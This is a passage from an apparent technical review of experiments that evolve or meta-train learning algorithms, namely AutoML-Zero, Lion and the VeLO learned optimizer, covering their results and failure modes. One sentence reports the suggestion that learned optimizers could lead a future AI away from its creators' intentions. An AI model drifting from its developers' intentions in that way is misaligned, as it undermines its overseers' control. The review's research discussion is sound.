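Real and colleagues tested each feature by removing it, retuning the remaining constants and measuring accuracy again. Removing the accumulated weights lowered accuracy by 4.11%, which is more than the program's entire 1.84-point lead over the two-layer network. Removing the products of inputs lowered it by 1.46%, the rescaling by 1.20%, and the noise by 0.16%. Removing two other pieces of code that had looked important made no significant difference. The two-layer network was a plain, hand-designed one, and a fairer comparison might have given it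 some of the same known techniques.

### How often the search finds a learner

The figure of 13 out of 20 measures how often the search beat a neural network, which is a stricter test than finding a program that learns at all. Real and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the search, intended as a baseline for other researchers, and it gives a better idea of how often learners appear. It started from empty programs, allowed only a short list of operations, and scored each program on ten tasks. They repeated it 100 times at each of several sizes and tested the resulting programs on 100 unseen tasks.

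With a single process running for about 12 hours, the best programs averaged 68.4% on the unseen tasks. Of these runs, 3% beat a linear model trained by gradient descent, which scored 70.2%, and none beat a two-layer network. With 100 processes, 59% of runs beat the linear model and 11% beat the network.

Each unseen task has its own pair of classes and its own random compression, so a program with fixed weights should be right about half the time. The average of 68.4% on one processor core, with little variation between runs, implies that selecting programs by their results produced one that learned from the examples with its own update rule in nearly every run. How well the programs learned depended strongly on the amount of computing.

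The variety of the search tasks also affected quality. In another set of tests, with 1,000 processes and 30 runs of each version, 13% of runs beat a network when every process used photographs, and 27% did when half used digits. When all of them used digits, no run succeeded on photographs. The difference between 13% and 27% may be due to chance, but the failure with digits alone is consistent with Chalmers's finding that a narrow range of tasks produces rules that don't generalize well.

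### Changing the tasks and watching the rule change

The most carefully controlled experiments in AutoML-Zero started the search from the backpropagation program and changed one thing about the tasks. Real and colleagues ran each experiment 30 times and compared it with 30 controls.

With 80 training examples instead of 800, 8 of the 30 runs and none of the controls evolved a version of ReLU with added noise, which helps prevent a network from memorizing its examples. When training lasted 10 passes through the data instead of 100, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of the controls. In one case, the program replaced its learning rate with its arctangent at every step, which lowers the rate from 0.37 to about 0.014 over the 8,000 steps of training.

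When the tasks used all ten image classes instead of two, 24 of the 30 runs computed the learning rate from the average of the weights (in the printed example, the sine of its absolute value), and none of the controls did. Real and colleagues do not know why this method helps.

These results are good evidence that the tasks shape the update rule in repeatable ways. They don't show whether learning can appear from scratch, since every run started with a working learner.

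Fitting the rule to the tasks can also go wrong. In some programs, the learning rate was the norm of a vector, which happened to be a good value on the small search tasks. If the vector's entries keep their typical size, going from 16 inputs to 3,072 makes the norm, and so the learning rate, about 14 times as large. Accuracy on the larger tasks could then drop dramatically, but tests on tasks similar to the search tasks would not reveal the problem. Real and colleagues call this hyperparameter coupling. They found such lines by hand and replaced them with constants that they could tune.

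### What the Learn function gave away

The framework provided each correct answer only at the Learn step, so that was the natural place for a program to use it. The clean division between a model that predicts and a rule that changes it is therefore partly a result of how the framework was designed.

However, the framework did not require Learn to do anything useful. Evolution had to find the model, the weights, the error and the direction of the correction, and with only one teacher it did well by storing the weights instead of learning them. In this respect, AutoML-Zero built in less than Chalmers or Bengio and colleagues did, since their programs could only change the weights of an existing network.

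The choice of tasks probably steered the search toward learning algorithms more than the choice of functions did. The teachers' output weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the best fixed prediction across many teachers is zero for every input. Built-in weights therefore improve a program's score by almost nothing, while even crude learning improves it somewhat. In most practical training, the tasks have much in common and a fixed solution can do fairly well. The experiments with many teachers provide little evidence about which kind of program would do better there.

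Real and colleagues point out that the search is also biased because programs see one example at a time, which rules out techniques that work on batches, and have no loops, so evolution must discover each layer of a deeper network separately. In 2020, they wrote that they had not yet evolved a fundamentally new algorithm. Some of the same researchers later started from a working optimizer instead of empty programs, which led to the Lion optimizer.

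### Programs with no learning step

*Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch* (Kelly, Park and colleagues, 2023), a direct successor to AutoML-Zero, removed the Learn function and evolved programs that control simulated robots. One function fills the memory with constants at the start of an episode, and another reads the sensors and chooses an action at every step. The outer loop selects programs by reward, but the programs receive neither the reward nor correct answers. A program can adapt only by changing its own memory while it acts.

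The harder of their two tasks used a four-legged robot in which one leg, chosen at random, goes limp at a random moment. It took 20 repeats of the search to find a program that could walk smoothly and cope with any broken leg. Only searches that could also evolve extra functions, called under certain conditions, found one. The best program reached a reward of 570, while the best neural network they trained for comparison reached 360. The program reduces the sensor readings to four possible states, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that a break in the regular rhythm of these states triggers the change in gait.

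The second task was to balance a pole on a cart while the track tilted, the motor changed strength and the joint friction varied. Only programs that had evolved with such changes could cope with them. As in the earlier experiments, the ability to adapt appeared when the search conditions required it.

Kelly and colleagues fully analyzed one of these programs. It keeps three running totals of past readings and actions and combines them with the current reading using fixed coefficients. This is mathematically a generalized form of a PID controller, a standard engineering device that responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The program adjusts to conditions it can't observe directly, but it has no separate model for an update rule to improve. A fixed formula with some memory is enough for a task that varies in only three ways. The result supports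 the idea that selection produces adaptation without a step reserved for learning, but gives much weaker support to the idea that it produces something like gradient descent.

Much of the later work has replaced random mutation with language models. *RecRSI* (2026) traces a line from AutoML-Zero's mathematical operations to systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which language models write the candidate programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve as following the usual evolutionary cycle, with a language model proposing the mutations. This is a far more practical way to search for code, but language models are trained on text and code that describe backpropagation many times. If such a system rediscovers backpropagation, selection may have contributed little. AutoML-Zero's random mutations used no such knowledge,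 so its results, though small in scale, are more informative about what selection can find.

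## Experiments that start from a working optimizer: Lion

AutoML-Zero used most of its compute to rediscover algorithms that people had known for decades. A search can look for new update rules instead if its designers supply the gradient and some working parts.

### Formulas from ready-made parts

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a recurrent network to write update rules. The network makes five choices at a time: two inputs x₁ and x₂, a function to apply to each (u₁ and u₂), and an operation b that combines the results. This gives

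Δw = α · b(u₁(x₁), u₂(x₂))

The result can serve as the update or as an input to another round of five choices, with at most four rounds. The available inputs include the gradient g, its running average m, the signs of both, and the complete updates of Adam and its predecessor RMSProp.

Bello and colleagues scored each rule by using it to train a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for five passes through the data, then measuring accuracy on held-out images. Reinforcement learning made the network more likely to generate rules that scored well. A search typically converged within a day on 100 processors.

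Many of the resulting rules contained the product sign(g)·sign(m), which is +1 when the current gradient has the same sign as its recent average and −1 when it doesn't. Bello and colleagues named two families of rules built on it:

- PowerSign: w ← w − α · e^(sign(g)·sign(m)) · g
- AddSign: w ← w − α · (1 + sign(g)·sign(m)) · g

PowerSign multiplies the ordinary gradient step by 2.72 when the gradient and its running average have the same sign, and by 0.37 when their signs differ. AddSign doubles the step in the first case and skips it in the second.

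The rules had mixed success on other tasks. PowerSign raised the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier for mobile phones to 73.9%, from 73.5% with RMSProp, and it beat Adam on a translation task. Adam did better on a small language-modeling task, with a test perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 63.3 against 64.8 for PowerSign. When Chen and colleagues later trained two vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images, PowerSign and AddSign did worse than all five hand-designed optimizers in the comparison. The researchers point out that this kind of search cannot change how an optimizer keeps its running averages, because the search is given those averages ready-made.

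### How the Lion search works

Chen and colleagues let evolution rewrite the whole optimizer, including what it stores between steps. Each line of a candidate program calls one of 45 functions, most of them ordinary mathematics such as square roots, sines and signs. One that matters later is interpolation, a weighted average of two inputs:

interp(x, y, a) = (1 − a)·x + a·y

AdamW takes nine lines in this language without the correction for starting at zero. With ten variables and two inputs per line, there would be roughly 10³³ programs of that length. Chen and colleagues tried more than two million random programs on a task that needed little compute, and the best was clearly worse than AdamW.

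The search that found Lion used a warm start, with an initial population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. It used regularized evolution with tournaments of two programs. Each mutation inserted a line, deleted a line, or changed one input of a line. Programs could keep lines that had no effect, because a mutation changed only one line and a useful change might need several. By the end of a run, about 70% of the lines were redundant.

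Before running a program, the search traces it symbolically, a step Chen and colleagues call abstract execution. This step replaces each input with a description of its type and shape to catch errors such as mismatched arrays. If the search finds an error, it mutates the parent again until the child is valid. Without this filter, invalid programs overwhelmed the search. Abstract execution also gives each program a code that records how its outputs depend on its inputs. If the code matches an earlier program's, the search reuses that program's cached score, as AutoML-Zero does with its fingerprints. Abstract execution also marks redundant lines so the search can skip them.

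The cache saved the most compute, because a run that generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs had to evaluate only 20,000 to 30,000 of them. Each evaluation took up to 20 minutes on one TPU v2, an older Google AI chip, and a run occupied 100 chips for about 72 hours. Results varied widely between runs, so Chen and colleagues repeated the search five times from AdamW and then started another round from the best program found. All the searches together took about 3,000 TPU v2 days.

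For comparison, they ran a random search and a search that could change only the constants in AdamW, each with four times as much compute as the evolutionary search. Evolution clearly beat both, so its advantage came from changes to the program's structure and not only from better tuning. But the comparison used scores on the small search tasks, which did not reliably predict performance on larger ones.

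### Meta-overfitting

A proxy task takes little compute and stands in for the tasks people care about. For images, Chen and colleagues used a three-layer vision transformer and a tenth of ImageNet, with the images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. For language, they used a two-layer transformer. The real tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger.

In many runs, scores on the proxy task kept rising while scores on a task about 500 times larger began to fall. Chen and colleagues call this meta-overfitting. It began about 15% of the way through one run and about 90% of the way through another. Across 50 runs, half overfitted early and the rest were spread over later points in the search. Runs that overfitted later tended to produce programs that worked better on the larger task.

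The rules Chalmers evolved on a single task had also failed on new tasks. In the Lion search, the tasks also differed in size, and the search never included the large ones. AutoML-Zero had already run into this problem when it found learning rates that happened to suit small inputs. A longer search would not have helped the runs that overfitted early, because after that point selection kept improving the score used in the search while the programs got worse at what the designers wanted.

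To deal with this, Chen and colleagues tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks. A program that beat the baseline on a task ten times the size of the proxy went on to one a hundred times the size, and so on. Without this second stage of selection, in addition to the evolutionary one, they would have had no good way to tell which programs to keep.

In *Efficient Non-Parametric Optimizer Search for Diverse Tasks*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2022) search directly on the tasks of interest. This avoids the gap between proxy and target tasks, but is practical only when the target tasks take little compute. In *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), language models propose the optimizers, and the final choice depends on long training runs because short ones can favour brittle candidates. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, still treats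 transfer from proxy tasks to full-scale training as an open question for each discovered rule.

### From the evolved program to Lion

The program that became Lion had 21 lines. Eight have no effect on the result, and abstract execution removes them automatically. One of the eight calls the sign function and never uses the answer. After some tidying, the following remains, where m and v are the two stores and s is the value of the learning-rate schedule:

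1. g ← clip(g, s), which shortens the gradient if it is longer than s
2. g ← arcsin(g)
3. m ← interp(g, v, 0.899)
4. q ← m·m
5. v ← interp(g, m, 1.109)
6. r ← √q
7. u ← m / r
8. d ← 0.4602·w
9. u ← u + d
10. s ← 0.0002·s
11. m ← cosh(u)
12. u ← u·s, the amount that the training loop subtracts from w

Chen and colleagues made the remaining simplifications by hand. They deleted line 11 because line 3 overwrites m at the next step before anything reads it, and deleted lines 1 and 2 after seeing no loss of quality without them. The nine lines that remain perform the same nine operations as AdamW, in a slightly different order and on different inputs.

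The most important difference is in lines 4, 6 and 7. AdamW divides m by the square root of a running average of g². The evolved program divides m by the square root of its own square, and

m / √(m²) = m / |m| = sign(m)

which is +1 or −1 unless m is zero. The size of m cancels out, so every weight moves by the same amount. The search could have called the sign function directly, but it arrived at the sign by changing the inputs to AdamW's division.

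Lines 3 and 5 look as if they need two stores, but m is only a temporary value. Write a for the constant in line 3 and b for the one in line 5. Substituting the first line into the second gives

v ← (1 − b)·g + b·[(1 − a)·g + a·v] = (1 − ab)·g + ab·v

This is a single running average with the factor ab. The constant in line 5 is above 1, so that line subtracts about a tenth of the current gradient, removing nearly all of the gradient that line 3 added. Chen and colleagues round the constants to 0.9 and 1.1, whose product is 0.99, and use 0.99 as Lion's default for this factor.

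The constants in the list above actually give 0.997, and the unrounded ones in the raw program give 0.998. A running average with factor β covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps, which is 100 for the default of 0.99 but more than 500 for the raw program. The published optimizer therefore has a much shorter memory than the evolved one, although Chen and colleagues describe the default as a product of the search. For language tasks, they tuned both factors by hand and shortened the memory further, using a factor of 0.98.

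The final algorithm is called Lion, a loose acronym of "evolved sign momentum". With m now standing for the only store, each step is

c = β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

w ← w − α·(sign(c) + λ·w)

m ← β₂·m + (1 − β₂)·g

The defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Lion does not need Adam's correction for moving averages that start at zero, because rescaling c does not change its sign.

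### One step with numbers

Suppose recent gradients for one weight have been mostly positive, so m = 0.02, and the next batch gives an unusual gradient of −0.3. Then c = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.012. Its sign is −1, so with α = 0.0001 and no weight decay, the weight rises by 0.0001. The store m becomes 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × (−0.3) = 0.0168, which is still positive. If the next gradient is zero, c is positive again and Lion moves the weight back down.

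With λ = 1 and a weight of 0.5, the decay would subtract 0.00005, half of that first step.

Two older sign-based rules are useful for comparison. In *signSGD*, Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied a rule that moves each weight by α against the sign of its current gradient, mainly to reduce communication when many machines train one network, since a sign takes a single bit. They also tested Signum, which uses the sign of a running average. The table uses the same learning rate and stored average for every rule, and for Adam it assumes that past gradients were typically about 0.1 in size.

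| Rule | What determines the step | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | g = −0.3 | +0.00003 |
| signSGD | sign of g = −1 | +0.0001 |
| Signum, β = 0.99 | sign of 0.0168 = +1 | −0.0001 |
| Lion | sign of −0.012 = −1 | +0.0001 |
| Adam | −0.012 / 0.1004 = −0.12 | +0.000012 |

Signum with β = 0.9 would also have moved the weight up, but its stored average would then be −0.012, so one unusual gradient would have flipped the average's sign. Lion's two factors let it respond quickly to a new gradient while its stored average still follows the longer trend. When Chen and colleagues trained a small vision transformer with a single factor instead, ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.46% to about 78.2%, whether that factor was 0.9 or 0.99.

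Adam moves the weight much less because recent gradients have disagreed. Lion always takes a full step, so it needs a smaller learning rate, usually a third to a tenth of AdamW's, and a larger λ to keep the weight decay equally strong.

### What was new in Lion

Sign-based training goes back at least to Rprop in 1993. Bernstein and colleagues pointed out that Adam becomes signSGD without its averaging, because g/√(g²) is the sign of g. The evolved program contains the same cancellation, with m in place of g. Experiments in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) suggest that Adam is close to a sign rule in practice too, since replacing its separate step sizes with one average step size for all weights made little difference.

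The search therefore didn't have to change AdamW much to arrive at a sign update. Lion's pair of interpolations is less familiar. It separates the average that Lion stores from the one it uses for the update. Nadam, a variant of Adam, also mixes the current gradient into its average before each step, but it has no separate factor for this. In *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, Chen, Liu and colleagues describe Lion as a mixture of known elements that fits no existing category of theoretically grounded optimizers, but they find that it solves a constrained optimization problem.

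The same search also turned up rules that people had already published, mostly when Chen and colleagues stopped it early. One program contains the lines

q ← v + g²

v ← interp(v, q, 0.0015)

Together, these add 0.0015·g² to v at every step. Dividing by the square root of such a growing total is the defining feature of Adagrad (2011), which *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (Altinel, 2025) describes as an early adaptive optimizer. The evolved version also caps the total at π, for no obvious reason. Another program resembles AdaBelief, which tracks how far each gradient departs from the average. When the proxy task had less data, the search more often found programs that better protect against memorizing the data. In AutoML-Zero, the task also affected which kind of rule the search selected.

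### The original results

Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each optimizer and compared Lion mainly with AdamW. They used Adafactor, a relative of Adam that takes less memory, for some of the largest models. The table gives a few of the comparisons with AdamW.

| Task | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 75.48% | 77.44% |
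| The same, with strong data augmentation | 80.12% | 80.77% |
| ImageNet accuracy, ResNet-50 | 76.34% | 76.45% |
| Image generation at 256 × 256, FID (lower is better) | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Filling in hidden words, perplexity of the largest model (lower is better) | 3.25 | 3.18 |

Lion's advantage was clearest for vision transformers trained without augmentation (random changes to the images that discourage memorization). With augmentation, the gain fell from about two percentage points to 0.65. It was also small on ResNet-50, an older type of network. On Google's much larger JFT image collection, Lion matched the accuracy of a bigger AdamW-trained model with one-third to one-fifth of the computing. In image generation, it reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps, but it did not clearly improve the base model of a text-to-image system.

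For language models, the result depended on the data. On two smaller collections of text, Lion reached the same perplexity as AdamW up to twice as fast. Chen and colleagues then trained models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a much larger collection, and saw no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor throughout training. Lion did slightly better on average on tests that give the model one example of a task. For the largest model, the average over 21 language-understanding tasks was 61.7 with Lion and 61.3 with Adafactor. Chen and colleagues call perplexity arguably the more reliable measure, so these scores are weak evidence that Lion has an advantage where training is most expensive.

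Lion's advantage over AdamW also depends on batch size. For ViT-B/16, AdamW worked best with batches of 256 images and Lion with batches of 4,096. At 32,000, Lion led by 77.9% to 75.4%, but below 64 it probably has no advantage. The proxy tasks all used batches of 64, and Chen and colleagues made the later test tasks larger by increasing model size and training steps. They apparently did not select Lion for its performance with large batches, so that strength may have been luck.

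The fitness measure may also have shaped Lion, because the search scored programs on held-out data rather than on training loss. In the first row of the table, the Lion-trained network had a higher training loss than the AdamW-trained one (0.75 compared with 0.61) but classified new images better. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sign operation acts like added noise, which can reduce memorization.

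Lion also uses less memory than AdamW, because it stores one number per weight instead of two, and it ran 2% to 15% faster per step. Google used it in the system that predicts clicks on search ads. All these comparisons come from the team that discovered Lion, and later benchmarks by other groups have been less favorable.

### Another search that arrived at a sign

Marfinetz (2025), in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, evolved rules that add up one to four terms from a list of seven, each with its own coefficient. The initial population contained plain gradient descent, Adam, AdamW and RMSProp as well as random rules. After 50 generations, the best rule was

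Δw = −α · (0.73·sign(g) + 3.63·m / (√v + ε))

The second term is Adam's, without the bias correction. On CIFAR-10, the evolved rule scored 0.697 to Adam's 0.647 on a measure that combines test accuracy with a small bonus for low training loss.

Marfinetz presents the result as independent, convergent evidence that sign-based updates work, but the seven terms available to the search already included both sign(g) and the Adam term. Evolution only had to keep both and set their coefficients, which is much easier than building a sign function from a division. The final population of 50 rules contained 102 copies of the sign term, since a rule could include it more than once. Copies in one population can share a common ancestor, so they don't count as separate discoveries.

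The search ran only once, on three small image tasks, with 500 training steps per evaluation. Fitness depended on test accuracy, and the final comparison used the same three tasks, so part of the lead over Adam may come from fitting those tests. Evolution also tuned the learning rate and its schedule for the new rule, while the study describes no comparable tuning for Adam. Marfinetz did not compare the rule with Lion.

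### How much came from the search

All three searches could use a sign function and were given some form of Adam, either as an ingredient or as a starting point. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent discoveries would be. It suggests that selection on short training runs favours sign-like updates when the search begins near Adam. A search that had to work out its own gradient, or that started from a different family of rules, might find a different kind of update.

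Evolution produced Lion by changing AdamW in a way that people had not. It changed what AdamW divides by, combined the two averages in an unusual way, and found constants that made the combination work. Neither random search nor tuning AdamW's constants did as well on the proxy tasks, even with four times the compute. People supplied the gradient, the training loop, the starting program and the list of functions. Afterwards, they tested the evolved programs on larger tasks and chose Lion partly because it was simple and used little memory. They also deleted the lines that made no difference and replaced the evolved memory length with a shorter one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space favours algorithms similar to popular ones, and that simplification still needs human work.

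Lion adds little evidence about whether selection produces learners, because a candidate could succeed only by learning. Each program applies the same short formula to every weight of a randomly initialized network, so it has no room to store a finished solution the way AutoML-Zero's programs could.

More recent searches, in which language models write the candidates, also tend to stay near their starting points. The baseline is now often Muon, a hand-designed rule from 2024 that treats the weights in each layer as a matrix and adjusts the whole update at once. *CliffSearch* (2026) reports four runs that started from Muon, Adam and AdamW, and one of those runs kept developing variants of Muon. Li and colleagues gave their system Muon's central operation as a building block. Its best optimizer rescales the rows of the matrix before that operation and then weakens unreliable parts of the update.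 On a language model with 1.1 billion weights, this optimizer reached a loss of 0.798 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.803 for Muon.

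## Experiments that train a neural network to be the optimizer: VeLO and its successors

The Lion search changed a written formula one line at a time. If the update rule is a neural network instead, the outer loop can change it gradually by adjusting the network's weights. Such a learned optimizer has the form

w ← w + u(g, s, ω)

where g is the gradient, s is whatever the optimizer has stored from earlier steps, and ω stands for the optimizer network's own weights.

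As with Lion, every successful candidate is a learner by design. These experiments are therefore more useful as evidence about how far a learned rule generalizes beyond its training tasks, and how it behaves when it is much less constrained than a formula.

### From one small task to thousands

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, as the optimizer. It had two layers of 20 units. The same LSTM updated every weight of the model being trained but kept a separate memory for each. They ran it for 100 steps at a time and backpropagated through stretches of 20 steps to update ω. On a small MNIST classifier, it beat Adam and three other hand-designed optimizers with tuned learning rates. It still beat them when the researchers doubled the number of hidden neurons, added a second hidden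 layer or trained for 200 steps. It failed when they replaced the classifier's sigmoid activation function with ReLU. Only the starting weights and the choice of examples had varied during meta-training, so the optimizer had never encountered another activation function.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, meta-trained an optimizer on about 6,000 tasks, including image classifiers, language models and simple mathematical functions. Optimizers meta-trained on small random subsets of these tasks performed poorly on held-out tasks, and performance improved greatly as the subsets grew. Chalmers had found the same with his ten coefficients. The optimizer meta-trained on all the tasks did slightly better on average than Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task, although results varied widely between tasks.

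A simple test showed that the learned optimizer had a bias towards small weights that no one had programmed. On the loss ½(x − y)², every point with x = y is equally good. From (3, 1), Adam goes to the nearest such point, (2, 2). The learned optimizer also moves towards the line x = y, but it drifts along that line towards (0, 0), as if the loss penalized large weights. The bias came from the outer loop's objective, not the inner loss, because meta-training had scored the optimizer on held-out data, where small weights often help.

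Metz and colleagues then replaced Adam in the outer loop with the finished optimizer and used it to train new learned optimizers from scratch. It did about as well as Adam for 10,000 outer updates, even though its meta-training had included no similar tasks. After that its performance worsened, probably because it had been meta-trained on runs of 10,000 steps. The new optimizers were no better than those trained with Adam. Metz and colleagues cite the suggestion by Hubinger and colleagues that learned optimizers could lead a future general AI away from its creators' intentions, but they see no immediate danger in their own results.

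### How VeLO computes an update

Two years later, much the same group built VeLO, short for "versatile learned optimizer". It has to run with little compute, because a large model has millions or billions of weights and each needs an update at every step. Metz and colleagues therefore split the work between two networks.

The larger network is an LSTM with 512 units that runs once for each weight tensor, an array of weights that belong together, such as the connections between two layers. The smaller network has two hidden layers of four neurons each and runs once for each weight. In a model with 100 million weights in 100 tensors, the LSTM runs 100 times per step and the smaller network runs 100 million times.

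The LSTM generates the weights of the tiny network by mixing sets of weights from a bank that meta-training has also tuned. Each tensor thus gets its own update rule, which can change from step to step. The LSTM also produces a number c that controls the step size. In slightly simplified form, the change to a weight is

Δw = 0.001 · d · e^(0.001·c) · ‖w‖

where d is the output of the tiny network and ‖w‖ is the overall size of the tensor. Because c is in an exponent, the LSTM can vary the step size over many orders of magnitude.

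The networks receive three main kinds of input:

- **Gradient history.** VeLO keeps running averages of the gradient with factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and of its square, as Adam does. It also keeps averages over the rows and columns of each tensor. The tiny network gets the values for its own weight, and the LSTM gets summary statistics for the tensor.
- **Loss.** The LSTM receives comparisons between recent and older averages of the training loss. These are near −1 when the loss is falling, 0 when it is flat and 1 when it is rising.
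- **Progress.** The LSTM receives tanh(10·(t/T − s)) for nine values of s, where t is the current step and T the planned total. With s = 0.9, this is almost −1 halfway through training, 0 at the 90% mark and 0.76 at the end, so it works as a soft switch for the final stage.

The LSTMs for different tensors also exchange information. The user has nothing to tune but must specify the number of training steps in advance.

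### The tasks and what counted as success

No existing collection of training tasks was large enough, so Metz and colleagues generated tasks at random. A task could be to train an image classifier, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, a language model or another learned optimizer. They also randomized the data, the batch size, and each model's depth, width and activation function, which could be a sine or cosine. To save computing, they favoured tasks that a separate network predicted would run quickly. Most of the models were therefore very small, and many of the images were only 4 to 32 pixels wide.

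They also altered the tasks to add variety, which they call task augmentation. In one version, the model stores a weight of 0.5 as 0.005 and multiplies it by 100 before use. The model's initial computations stay the same, but a step of 0.001 in the stored number now changes the effective weight by 0.1. An optimizer that relies on one typical scale of weights will do badly on some of these tasks. Other alterations added delays, noise or rounding errors to the gradients.

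The meta-objective was the training loss at the end of the run. Most earlier work had used the average loss over the run, but Metz and colleagues found that targeting the final loss made it lower. Since a loss of 2 can be good on one task and terrible on another, they rescaled the outer gradient from each task to the same length before averaging. They acknowledge that the outer loop then no longer minimizes any well-defined quantity. VeLO's base objective is therefore less definite than "low final loss on the average task".

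### Estimating the outer gradient without backpropagation

Improving ω requires knowing how a small change in it affects the final loss. Backpropagation can compute this in principle, but it has to pass back through every inner step, multiplying by a factor at each one. Over 200 steps, a typical factor of 1.1 makes the effect grow about 190 million times, while a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to less than a billionth of its original size. In long runs, the resulting gradients can be huge, negligible or mostly noise.

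Andrychowicz and colleagues had limited the problem by backpropagating through only 20 steps. But the rule that looks best over a short stretch may not be best over a full training run.

VeLO's outer loop uses evolution strategies instead. It makes small random changes ε to ω, trains models with each changed version, and combines the final losses:

slope of L at ω ≈ (1 / (n·σ²)) · Σᵢ L(ω + εᵢ) · εᵢ

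Here L is the final loss, n is the number of random changes and σ is their typical size. Suppose ω is a single number equal to 1, L(ω) = ω², and the two changes are +0.1 and −0.1. The losses are 1.21 and 0.81, and the estimate is (1.21 × 0.1 − 0.81 × 0.1) / (2 × 0.01) = 2, which is the true slope. VeLO's outer loop uses opposite pairs like this one. Both members of a pair get the same starting weights and data, so chance differences mostly cancel.

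The estimate depends only on how the runs end, so it involves no long product of factors that could explode. It also averages over nearby values of ω, which smooths out sudden jumps in the loss. Despite its name, the method has little in common with regularized evolution, because it keeps a single ω and moves it along an estimated gradient.

Its weakness is the amount of computing it needs, because each estimate requires complete training runs. Meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months, using up to roughly 4,000 of Google's AI chips for about a month. Metz and colleagues had enough computing for only one run at full scale, so nobody knows how much the results of another run would differ.

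The researchers also intervened during that run. After 17 days on the smallest tasks, they saw signs of meta-overfitting and switched to larger ones. When VeLO began to diverge on some evaluation tasks, they went back to an earlier version and doubled the outer batch size. Finally, they raised the maximum length of inner runs from 20,000 to 200,000 steps because VeLO did badly on long runs. They call the procedure ad hoc and hard to replicate. Lion also depended on people watching for meta-overfitting, but they intervened mostly by choosing among finished programs.

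### The results on 83 tasks

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, each of which takes less than an hour on one chip. They measured speed by how many steps Adam, at the best learning rate tested, would need to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. VeLO was faster on every task, more than four times as fast on about half of them, and more than 16 times as fast on over 14%.

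A single run of VeLO also did better than NAdamW, which adds Nadam's form of momentum to AdamW, on more than 85% of the tasks. The NAdamW result for each task was the best from 1,000 settings, including learning-rate schedules.

The comparison with Adam favors VeLO, because Adam's learning rate stayed fixed during training while VeLO could change its step sizes. The paper also reports a stricter comparison on 109 tasks, with baselines that include learning-rate schedules. There, VeLO had a higher median speedup than the heavily tuned NAdamW (2.18 versus 1.75), but it was much less reliable. Its speedup at the fifth percentile was 0.02, compared with 1.07 for NAdamW.

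Most of these results concern training loss, which meta-training targeted, rather than performance on new data. Metz and colleagues concede that a different selection of tasks could make any optimizer look strongest. Outside evaluators later disputed some of their claims.

### Schedules that nobody programmed

People who train neural networks often raise the learning rate gradually at the start (warm-up) and lower it later (decay). VeLO's designers programmed neither into it, but when they tracked its step sizes on three small models, the steps grew rapidly at first and then gradually shrank. Step sizes also varied by up to a factor of a million between tensors of the same model, far more than with any hand-designed optimizer they examined.

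They also trained two models for lengths between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Whatever the length, the loss fell sharply just before the end of the run.

VeLO's inputs and meta-objective together made such behavior likely. The LSTM receives the fraction of training completed, and only the final loss counted in meta-training. Large steps make quick progress but keep the loss from settling, so a rule can score well by taking large steps for most of the run and small ones at the end. Under VeLO, the loss sometimes levels off or rises for a while during training. AutoML-Zero had also evolved shrinking learning rates when training was short.

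The late drop in VeLO's curve shows that when the score depends only on the outcome, outer-loop training can produce behavior that looks like giving up immediate gains for a later goal. The drop is not evidence that VeLO compares plans or contains an objective, because a fixed response to the progress input could produce the same curve.

### Where VeLO breaks down

Metz and colleagues report four main kinds of failure and attribute them to differences between the new task and those in meta-training.

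VeLO falls behind tuned optimizers when models have more than about 500 million weights. Few of the models used in meta-training were even 5% of that size. A language model with 8 billion weights was unstable when trained with VeLO and did worse than with untuned Adafactor, even though VeLO used four times the batch size. Smaller models could have problems too. Many runs of a language model with 100 million weights diverged because the signals inside the network kept growing until the computer could no longer represent them precisely. A little weight decay fixed this. The small models in meta-training probably never reached that point, so meta-training didn't select against the growth.

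VeLO's performance deteriorates as runs approach and exceed 200,000 steps, the length of the longest runs in its meta-training. On a network that predicts the energy of crystals, VeLO got better results in 46,000 steps than the usual optimizer did in 184,000, but its results were worse in runs of 200,000 steps or more than in shorter ones.

**Continued training.** Every inner run in meta-training began with random weights and stopped at the planned step. If a user trains past that step, the progress input takes values that never occurred in meta-training, and the loss tends to drift upwards. Restarting VeLO on the partly trained model often makes the loss jump, because VeLO's early steps suit random weights. The same happens with a model partly trained by another optimizer, so VeLO is poorly suited to fine-tuning. Of four remedies tested on 620 tasks, keeping VeLO's memory and increasing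 the planned number of steps usually worked best.

VeLO's meta-training included no reinforcement learning. With one standard reinforcement learning method, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned to walk but earned much less reward than one trained with Adam. With another standard method, the VeLO-trained robot learned only to stand still.

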